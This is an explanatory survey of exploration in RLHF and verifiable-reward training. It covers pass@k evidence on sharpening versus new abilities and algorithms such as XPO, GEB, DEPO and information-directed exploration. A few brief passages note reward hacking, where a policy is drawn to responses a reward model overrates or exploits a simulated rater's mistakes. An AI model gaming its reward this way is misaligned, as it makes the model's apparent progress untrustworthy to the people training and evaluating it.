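Someone who asks for the boiling point of water or a summary of a contract wants the same good answer every time. A model should also express doubt in its wording rather than by varying its answers at random. If the evidence makes a claim 70% likely, the model should say "probably" every time, instead of "yes" to seven people and "no" to three.

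Variety helps when someone samples many responses and can use the differences between them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a supervised model may be better for writing stories, generating varied attacks to test another model, and sampling many answers to keep the best. Near-copies of a wrong answer also do little to raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Drug designers who use language models to propose molecules have a similar problem, because testing each molecule is expensive and a repeat is wasted. On one such task, GX-Chen and colleagues' adjusted reward raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834.

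A person who sees only one response may not notice a loss of variety. If a thousand people ask for a café name and all get the same appealing suggestion, each may be satisfied until they discover that other cafés have the same name.

Users can sometimes recover variety by changing the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made responses more varied, and text-davinci-002 chose numbers much more evenly when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter. So fine-tuning can leave a model able to produce responses that it rarely gives to ordinary requests. But if the fixed prompts used in RLHF don't bring out those responses, the reward model never scores them during training.

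## Whether fine-tuning adds abilities the starting model lacked

Fine-tuning may mostly raise the probability of responses the starting model could already write, and seldom find new ones. Researchers call this sharpening. Training could instead find solutions that the starting model would practically never have produced, as it did for AlphaGo. Narrow sampling makes sharpening likely but not certain, because each update changes what the policy samples next, and many small changes could add up to something new.

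The cleanest tests use verifiable rewards. When RLHF fails to improve a policy, either the policy never sampled a better response or the reward model scored it wrongly. An answer checker rarely makes scoring errors, so the limit on sampling is easier to see. It also clearly separates solved problems from unsolved ones, which a reward model can't do for stories or advice. But these experiments test a method related to RLHF. RLHF runs are usually shorter, mostly use a KL penalty and start from a supervised model, so their gains and losses may differ in size.

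### How accuracy can rise while fewer problems stay within reach

The tests rely on pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. The starting model solves each of 60 problems in 30% of attempts, each of another 30 in only 1% of attempts, and the last 10 never. Training raises the 30% success rate to 70% but lowers the 1% rate to 0.1%.

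| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 42.0% |
| 8 | 58.9% | 60.2% |
| 16 | 64.3% | 60.5% |
| 256 | 87.7% | 66.8% |
| 4,096 | 90.0% | 89.5% |

Training more than doubles accuracy, but with 256 attempts at each problem the trained model solves about 67 problems and the starting model about 88. The starting model first solves more problems at k = 10 attempts. By 4,096 attempts the two are almost level again, because training made the 30 hard problems ten times harder to solve but still solvable.

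### Where the starting model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family. It covers six mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks and two benchmarks of mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

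They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model gained 15 points of accuracy on the test problems and lost less than 1 point at k = 256. In the next 300 steps, it gained only 3 more points of accuracy and lost more than 4 at k = 256. Five other training algorithms gave similar results, and models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the starting model at k = 256 on the test problems.

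Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, and its starting model solved those 19 and four others. In one stretch of about fifty coding problems, the trained model solved 20 and the starting model solved 23, but the trained model solved one that the starting model missed.

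Their evidence about the reasoning itself is weaker. It uses perplexity, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. The starting model gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, as it did to its own most typical solutions. But this test covered only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a rare step that is decisive. Five tokens with a 1% chance each make a response ten billion times less likely, but raise the perplexity of a thousand-token response by only about 2%.

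A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote) beat its starting model at every k tested. A model of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems when a teacher supplied the solutions, which suggests that reinforcement learning was limited more by search than by the model's capacity.

### Longer training

ProRL (2025) disagrees, arguing that this pattern appears only in domains where the starting model is already well trained, and that prolonged reinforcement learning can greatly expand what a model solves in other domains. Its training recipe includes a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the policy can keep moving away from where it began.

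Four of ProRL's developers also worked on a less favourable re-test. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled each model up to 8,192 times per mathematics question and up to 2,048 times on most other tasks. They then recorded which questions each model solved at least once. For the second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model, the counts were:

| | Mathematics questions | Other questions |
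|---|---|---|
| Both models solved | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model solved | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model solved | 62 | 113 |
| Neither solved | 127 | 666 |

The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model could not, but failed 175 that the starting model could solve. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, as ProRL's developers would expect, but so were most of the losses. Gains and losses were closer to equal in larger models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23.

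Chance accounts for some of this turnover. If two models each solve a question once in n attempts on average, and each gets n attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it and the same chance that only the second does. Chance adds about equally to gains and losses, so it can't explain a ratio of almost four to one, but some of the 48 gains may be due to chance rather than new abilities.

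ProRL did much better than the starting model on some logic puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, its single attempts succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model's, though both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Part of this lead could have come from learning the answer format, since ProRL had trained on puzzles from this collection. Wu and colleagues therefore corrected the starting model's formatting before scoring it, and ProRL still led.

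They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt per problem (41% against 36%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). The starting model scored 63% with 256 attempts, so supervised fine-tuning had increased the share of problems the model could solve in that many attempts, while reinforcement learning had reduced it.

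### What a success in thousands of attempts proves

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. Pass@k can therefore show only how rare a correct answer is. If a model fails n times in a row, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1.2% for 256 attempts and 0.04% for 8,192. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average would still fail all 256 attempts in 28% of tests, so solving that problem after fine-tuning does not prove a new ability.

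Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, but a starting model's final answers vary more than a trained model's, which gives it more chances to be right by accident. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL training roughly halved the entropy of the final answers.

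Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school-level word problems, the starting model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though six AIME problems is a very small sample. Coding provides better evidence because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. The starting models overtook the trained ones on coding too.

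Even a real success in one attempt out of a thousand is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Fine-tuning that raises the success rate to one in two gives that person an ability they didn't have in practice, whether or not the starting model's success rate was zero.

### Replications and rebuttals from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replicated the fall in pass@256 but dispute its meaning. For a small increase in a problem's success rate p, pass@k rises at the rate

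k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 256, this is about 198 at p = 0.1% and almost zero at p = 12.5%. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts is already nearly certain to be solved within 256, so further training on it can't raise pass@256, although it can still narrow the policy and make other problems harder to solve. Overall pass@256 could therefore fall even if some problems became newly solvable. They found that some problems that a 7-billion-parameter starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

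Chance could explain some of those switches, so their second experiment is more persuasive. They trained only on problems where all eight of the policy's attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. The policy had no successful attempts to reinforce, but each wrong answer received a reward of −1, which lowered its probability and left more probability for other answers, including correct ones.

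Their final method, which trains mostly on such problems, avoided losses more clearly than it produced gains. At k = 256 it matched the starting model on one hard benchmark (78.5%) and was 0.2 points ahead on another. Its largest improvement, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, is three more problems solved out of thirty.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training can lose solutions that a perfect optimiser would reinforce. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method used in many of these experiments, samples a group of responses to one prompt and weights each by

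(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every response in the group is wrong, all the weights are zero and the prompt provides no reward signal. For a problem with a 1% success rate, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. Updates on other prompts still change the shared parameters, so a rare solution can become even less likely before training samples it. As expected from this mechanism, the losses were mainly on problems that the starting model rarely solved in one attempt but often solved within 256.

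Zhou's remedy is almost the reverse of Chen and colleagues'. It applies the reward only to prompts that the starting model solved at least once in eight attempts, and holds the policy close to the starting model on the rest. This also improved pass@k at large k over standard training. The two results are compatible if the damage comes from updates on solved problems making the model worse at rarely solved ones, because Chen and colleagues' method removes most of those updates and Zhou's protects the rarely solved problems from them.

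Outside help expands the range of problems a model can solve more than either method does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the paper's own method raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, a teacher model supplied worked solutions to twenty problems at or just beyond the limit of what the policy could solve, and reinforcement learning then made the policy more reliable. The gain is evidence that reinforcement learning can build on new solutions, but those solutions came from the teacher. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) preserved the starting model's pass@k at large k without a teacher, by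 adding an exploration bonus.

A different argument is that sharpening itself can create abilities. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem 0.24% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the rate for the whole problem to 17%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this by training models only on single operations in four artificial algebra systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the longer problems well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

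They call the result a new ability because the starting model would fail such a problem in any realistic number of attempts. This slightly overstates their own example, since a success rate of 0.24% gives a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. But the claim is stronger for longer problems. At twenty steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 3 in 100 billion to about 1 in 1,250, which could make training on such a problem possible for the first time.

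*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, a paper from November 2026, supports the sharpening view with evidence from a model's internal activations instead of pass@k. It concludes that training improved behaviour by changing the final output distribution, not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. That finding concerns one kind of representation, and better single steps could still add up to solutions the model could not reach before.

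The evidence so far suggests that standard training with verifiable rewards mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Models gain some new solutions but usually lose more, and the losses depend on which problems developers train on and for how long. Any limit on new abilities applies to the runs studied, most of which used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Models of late 2026 have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so AI systems as a whole can find solutions people didn't already know. These proofs alone don't show that exploration during training was the cause, since better pretraining, many attempts at each problem, and more reliable long chains of familiar steps could also have contributed.

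### Learned rewards

A learned reward doesn't clearly separate solved problems from unsolved ones, so researchers have mostly measured how much RLHF improves a model, not whether it adds abilities the model lacked. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than twenty models to see whether more data and computing power helped. With over 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily throughout training. Scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then barely moved.

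More samples and a larger reward model helped only a little. These are average scores over five tests of reasoning and knowledge for a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO:

| Policy | Four responses per prompt | Sixteen responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a 9-billion-parameter reward model | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| Trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The supervised model scored 50.7 before this training. Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy.

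The experiment combined RLHF with training on correctness, because its reward model learned from human preferences for chat and from correctness labels for mathematics and code. The test closest to ordinary RLHF was AlignBench, which measures the quality of general chat responses. On AlignBench, sampling sixteen responses per prompt made the policy significantly worse, and the smaller reward model worked better than the larger one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the human preferences.

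More prompts can even lower overall performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a drop when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes it to a shortage of good prompts.

Weak exploration doesn't explain all of this. Hou and colleagues also used their reward models for best-of-N sampling, which improved reasoning scores considerably more than PPO training with the same number of responses per prompt. Best-of-N has an advantage because it samples N answers and uses the reward model to choose one, while the trained policy gives a single answer without the reward model. Still, the better answers were already among a handful of samples and the reward model could identify them, so PPO failed to teach the policy to give answers that required no further exploration to find.

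## Algorithms that explore deliberately

Most algorithms that explore deliberately follow the principle of optimism. When the data leave a response's reward uncertain, the algorithm acts as if the reward were at the high end of the plausible range. The response then either earns a high reward or receives a label that corrects the estimate. The upper confidence bound method does this for a small number of options by adding an uncertainty margin to each one's estimated reward. A language model has far too many possible responses to keep a separate margin for each, so researchers build optimism into the training objective or use uncertainty to decide which samples to label.

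### XPO step by step

XPO, from Xie and colleagues, adds one term to online DPO. DPO itself reads the formula for the reward-tilted distribution backwards. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) = β · log Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward for each response, up to a constant. DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels:

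loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

XPO starts from the reference model and repeats three steps:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference model.
2. Ask a labeller which is better, and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the next policy to minimise the DPO losses on all pairs so far, plus α times the sum of log π(ỹ|x) over all the reference-model samples so far.

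At the end, it keeps whichever of these policies does best on validation data. With α = 0, this is almost the same as online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. With α above zero, the extra term lowers the probability of every reference-model sample, good or bad.

To see why this is optimistic, rearrange the formula for the implied reward:

c(x) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

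For an optimal policy, c(x) is also the highest penalised value that any policy can achieve on that prompt. If the probability of an ordinary response falls while its reward stays fixed, c(x) rises. The new policy would be optimal only if some other response were worth more.

In the two-response example where online DPO fails, the first pair almost certainly contains the ordinary response twice, so every policy has the same DPO loss. XPO's extra term breaks the tie in favour of the policy that gives the ordinary response the least probability. With only two responses, that policy produces the good one, so XPO can compare the two in the second round. In a real language model, however, probability taken from an ordinary answer can go to gibberish as well as to a better answer.

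Xie and colleagues prove that after T rounds, XPO falls short of the optimal penalised value by at most about

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2 · R_max) · √( C · log(N·T/δ) · (log T)² / T )

N is the number of candidate policies, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and V_max limits the size of the implied rewards. C is the coverability, which resembles the coverage coefficient but replaces the reference model with the best possible sampling distribution. In the two-response example, C is at most 2 because a distribution can split evenly between the responses, while the reference model's coverage ratio is about 268,000 at β = 0.01.

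The amount of data needed therefore grows only polynomially with C and the required accuracy, and no longer exponentially with 1/β. It still scales with the factor exp(2 · R_max), which Chen and colleagues later removed.

The experiments are less decisive than the theorem. After three large rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another test of chat quality, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. But Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can shift these win rates by 3 to 4 points. An existing model trained on the best and worst of eight samples per prompt, a cruder way to explore, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, using four times as many generated responses.

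Two similar methods appeared just before XPO. SELM (self-exploring language models) adds much the same bonus to DPO but has no guarantee about how much data it needs. VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation) has a guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, though its data requirement depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

### A bonus that changes nothing

The theory behind SELM and VPO starts from a more general bonus. The algorithm fits a reward model to the comparisons but favours reward models under which some policy could achieve a high penalised value:

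choose r to minimise: comparison loss of r − κ · (highest J(π) that any policy can reach under r)

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under a KL penalty this bonus does nothing. Training with it and training without it lead to the same set of optimal policies.

This is because the highest penalised value is c(x), the constant in the algebra above that cancels out of every comparison. Adding 100 to every score on a prompt raises the bonus by 100 but changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor the best policy, so the bonus does not favour one policy over another.

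With some other penalties, the bonus is harmful. One example is KL(π_ref ‖ π), which measures the divergence in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues show that with this penalty, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's samples. This average is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so the bonus pulls the policy back to where it started. XPO's term has the opposite effect, because it lowers the probability of those samples.

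The objection applies more to the general formula than to the methods as used in practice. If you fix the constant c(x) by requiring reference-model responses to have an average reward of zero, then c(x) equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. Raising c(x) then means making those responses less likely, which is what XPO does. VPO uses a fixed "calibration" distribution of responses in its bonus. Li and colleagues accept that XPO, SELM and VPO satisfy their test of optimism with such adaptations.

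The general exploratory bonus (GEB) is a family of bonuses that push the policy harder towards a response the more rarely earlier policies sampled it, with the reference model standing in for those earlier policies. The simplest ones average, over reference-model samples, a quantity that falls as π(y|x) rises, such as −π(y|x) or 1/π(y|x). XPO's −log π(y|x) also belongs to the family. GEB also works with penalties other than KL. To avoid making good answers less likely, the method applies the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison.

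These are win rates against the starting model, with a KL penalty:

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, range of three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

Every version of GEB beat plain DPO on both models, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, while none of the three older methods beat it on both. Gaps of this size are suggestive at best, because random seeds can affect results considerably in such experiments. GEB also barely changed the variety of wording.

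A second experiment tests exploration better because it uses problems whose correct answers are harder to find by ordinary sampling. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. After training on the remaining problems, GEB reached a pass@16 of 64.6% to 65.8% on OlympiadBench, compared with 57.8% for DPO, and 28.2% to 29.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 23.2%. An answer checker supplied the labels, so reward-model errors can't explain the gain.

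### Uncertainty from past comparisons

Rarity under the reference model is a crude measure of uncertainty, because a rare response can still closely resemble many that labellers have already judged. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from May 2026, introduces DEPO, which measures what past comparisons have covered.

DEPO turns each response into a vector by averaging the reference model's final-layer activations over its tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. It represents a pair of responses by the difference between their vectors, ψ. The uncertainty about which response is better is then

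b = γ · √( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ ), with V = λI + sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons

where γ sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps V invertible. Take λ = 1, γ = 1 and differences of length 1. After 99 comparisons along one direction, the uncertainty for another pair in that direction is 0.1. For a pair in a perpendicular direction that no comparison has touched, it is 1.

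In theory, with d features and T rounds, the exploration part of the regret grows roughly as d · √T in the worst case, but as √(d·T) if the sampled pairs vary enough in every direction. A fixed bonus can't take advantage of that variation.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three rounds of training. They compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO, which uses Chen and colleagues' preference-based bonus. A separate test trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on preferences for programs that passed more test cases.

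| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Easy coding problems solved | Medium coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 36.1% | 57.6% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2% | 58.4% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 40.1% | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6% | 62.5% | 18.8% |

The uncertainties on the first two columns are mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 points, so XPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval looks more reliable here than in XPO's original test. DEPO's lead is clearest in coding. Its comparisons also covered the 512 directions more evenly than the other methods' comparisons did.

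It is harder to say how much DEPO gains from tracking uncertainty. In the objective it optimises in practice, b is a fixed number inside a sigmoid, and with the paper's settings it is about 0.02 for a typical pair. That changes how strongly the bonus pushes on a response by at most about 2%. Very unfamiliar pairs have a larger b, but for most pairs DEPO's bonus acts much like one that ignores past comparisons.

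DEPO's tests also conflict with Xie and colleagues' advice on sampling for XPO. Xie and colleagues draw one response of each pair from a fixed distribution, such as the reference model, because drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm exploring when β is small. DEPO did better when both came from the current policy. Its win rate on general prompts was 92.5%, against 91.7% when one came from the reference model, and its average reward was much higher. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument against comparing new responses with weak ones.

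### Sampling many responses and labelling few

XPO, GEB and DEPO all change the training objective, sample from the resulting policy and collect labels for the samples. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can be efficient in the worst case, whatever bonus it uses.

They call an algorithm proper if every response it sends for labelling is a plain sample from some policy in its class. Their theorem covers policies of the form π_ref(y|x) · exp(score/β), normalised to sum to 1, where the score is a weighted sum of d features. It assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture under which certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Under this assumption, no proper algorithm can both keep its number of labels polynomial in d and 1/β and run in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). That time limit is generous, since when rewards run from 0 to 1, exp(1/β)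 samples would be enough to find a rare response by brute force.

The proof encodes a logic problem in the features. Each response represents one clause of a logical formula, except for a blank response that provides no information about the reward. Nearly every policy produces the blank response almost all the time, except those whose weights solve a large part of the problem, and finding such weights is as hard as the problem itself. A better loss function doesn't help, because the difficulty is in finding a policy that produces informative responses.

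SpannerSampling, their alternative, avoids the problem by sampling far more responses than it labels:

1. Draw many pairs from the reference model. Request labels for a pair only if it differs in a direction that the labelled pairs cover poorly, using the same kind of test as DEPO. The resulting set of labelled pairs is the "spanner".
2. Estimate the feature weights from all the labels so far.
3. Draw a response from the reward-tilted distribution for that estimate, have it labelled along with an ordinary reference-model response, and return to step 2.

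The number of labels in step 1 depends on the number of features and the required accuracy. Drawing ten times as many pairs makes a rare, informative response more likely to appear, but doesn't change the limit on labels.

Step 3 uses rejection sampling. The algorithm draws a response from the reference model, accepts it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), and draws again if it rejects the response. When a response differs from its partner in a direction that the spanner covers poorly, the algorithm treats the difference in reward as zero. This is the opposite of optimism, but it prevents an unreliable reward estimate from causing the algorithm to reject most draws.

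For rewards between 0 and R_max, a shortfall of ε and a failure probability of δ, the costs are, up to constants and some logarithms:

labels: (R_max² / β) · d² · log²(1/δ) / min{ε, β}

samples: C_cov · (R_max² / β²) · (labels)²

Coverage has moved entirely into the sampling cost, where the lower bound on computation says it has to be.

SpannerSampling also doesn't produce an ordinary trained model, so it has to run its rejection sampler again to answer each prompt. This takes on the order of C_cov draws, and C_cov is about 9,900 in the example with responses A, B and C at β = 0.25. Developers would probably have to train an ordinary model to imitate the results before anyone could use them. The guarantee also assumes fixed features, as if fine-tuning changed only the last layer of the network.

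### Novelty in the model's own representations

Tuyls and colleagues turned selecting informative samples into a practical method, RepExp. It represents each response by its averaged activations, compressed to 512 numbers, much as DEPO later did. Given a large pool of responses to one prompt, it picks one at random and then repeatedly adds the response least well covered by those already chosen. Only the chosen responses go to an answer checker.

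With Qwen-2.5-14B, this improved checking efficiency by more than 50% on four sets of mathematics and coding problems, compared with choosing from the pool at random. The gains were largest on hard questions. They depended on the quality of the representations, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing or did worse. RepExp failed on a pool sampled at high temperature, probably because incoherent text looks novel too.

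This reduces the number of checks but not the amount of sampling, since the model still has to write the whole pool. It is worthwhile when checking is expensive. Real checks of protein designs, for example, require laboratory work. In a test that used software predictions instead, RepExp needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible protein, compared with 240.3 for random choice.

Tuyls and colleagues also used novelty during training. They gave each response in GRPO a bonus, on top of the correctness reward, based on how much it differed from the others in its group. On AIME 2024, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. Across three mathematics tests, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match the GRPO model's 256-attempt result. The bonus also moved the policy toward answers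 that were less likely under the starting model, whereas ordinary GRPO moved it toward more likely ones.

All these tests used checkable answers or a fixed standard of plausibility. With a learned reward model, a novelty bonus would also lead the policy to responses like D, which the reward model badly overrates. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to explore without encouraging such reward hacking.

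A novelty bonus moves the policy away from its old answers but not necessarily towards good ones, whereas written criticism can show it how to improve. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the policy its own failed attempts and critiques of them, then ask it to write a better answer. When nearly all the ordinary attempts fail, they replace one of the failures in the training data with a successful revision. On chat tasks, the method matched the final performance of ordinary training in about 2.2 times fewer steps. The critiques came from a 235-billion-parameter model and the policies had about 8 billion parameters, so some of the gain probably comes from the stronger model's knowledge rather than from better search.

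### Google DeepMind's experiment

The largest reported saving in human feedback comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in March 2026. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It converted its scores for two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability, then sampled its choice using that probability.

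One study compared offline, periodic and online RLHF with information-directed exploration, in which the rater judges the most uncertain pair among sixteen samples. Periodic RLHF retrains from scratch at intervals on all the comparisons so far, while online RLHF and information-directed exploration update the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons.

The deliberate version measures its reward model's uncertainty by the spread of a hundred extra estimates of each score. Each extra estimate adds the outputs of two small networks to the main estimate. One network has random weights that never change, and the other is trained on the comparisons. Training brings the hundred estimates together on familiar responses, but the random networks keep them apart on unfamiliar ones. The small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

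Earlier online methods collapsed partway through training. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to their training signal, which is the probability that a response beats its rival, minus 1/2. With this "affirmative nudge", training slightly raises the probability of a response that only ties with its rival. The nudge stopped the collapse without a lower learning rate. Asghari and colleagues also tried online methods that update the policy directly without a reward model, as online DPO does, but could not make them competitive.

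Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, and on a narrower range of prompts.

The paper's headline figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate with the curve

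win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method. Extending the curves, they predict that a million labels with exploration would match a billion labels without it. No run used more than 200,000 labels, so this extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the data. Going from a tenfold saving to a 1,000-fold one also implies that each further tenfold increase in labels for the exploring method is worth about a 150-fold increase for the offline one. The formula assumes that both methods will eventually win every comparison. If the exploring method levelled off earlier, because a 9-billion-parameter model can improve only so much, the predicted saving would be wrong.

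The simulated rater is a more basic limitation. It follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the learned reward model assumes, while real people can be inconsistent in ways that no single score captures. The final win rates also came from this simulator, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would appear to have improved. A test with real raters could show a smaller saving.

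### Online updating and exploration

The tenfold saving reflects both updating online and choosing pairs deliberately. Asghari and colleagues plot separate learning curves and describe both gains as enormous, but they report the number of labels saved only for the complete method compared with offline RLHF.

The gap between online RLHF and information-directed exploration measures the effect of exploration more cleanly. The main difference between them is whether the rater sees a random pair of responses or the most uncertain pair. The reward model in information-directed exploration also has a slightly more complex output layer, but that change didn't improve the other versions.

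The gap between offline and online RLHF is harder to interpret, because the two versions differ in more than the source of their labels. The offline version trains its policy on random pairs of fresh responses. The online version also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses and uses the affirmative nudge. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh labels could therefore come from a better way of training the policy. Asghari and colleagues developed and tuned each version separately, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

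In the DEPO experiments, repeated rounds of training improved win rates far more than the exploration bonus did. Ordinary DPO's win rate on held-out prompts rose from 62.4% after one round to 72.5% after three, and the best exploration method added only 1.6 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of online updating, because later rounds also added more data.

Sampling also limits what DeepMind's method can explore, because the policy picks each token of its sixteen candidates from only the five most likely. If an excellent answer needs a token that the policy ranks sixth, the policy can't write that answer, and the algorithm can't choose it for labelling, until other updates have moved that token into the top five.

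## Training on samples selected or weighted by reward

Best-of-N sampling beat PPO on reasoning in Hou and colleagues' experiments, so their reward models could identify better answers than the policy usually gave. The simplest way to transfer that knowledge to the policy is to sample several responses, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train on them with ordinary next-token prediction.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

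In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert describes a four-step method in which the developer chooses prompts, samples N responses to each, scores them all, and fine-tunes on the best ones with the same loss as for human demonstrations. He suggests sampling 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, at a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0, because near-identical responses differ too little for selection to help much.

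The developer can keep the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses to each, taking the top five overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another, whose best score is only 0.6. Selecting overall therefore favours easy prompts. It also relies on comparing scores across prompts, which may not be valid because the reward model learned only from pairs of responses to the same prompt.

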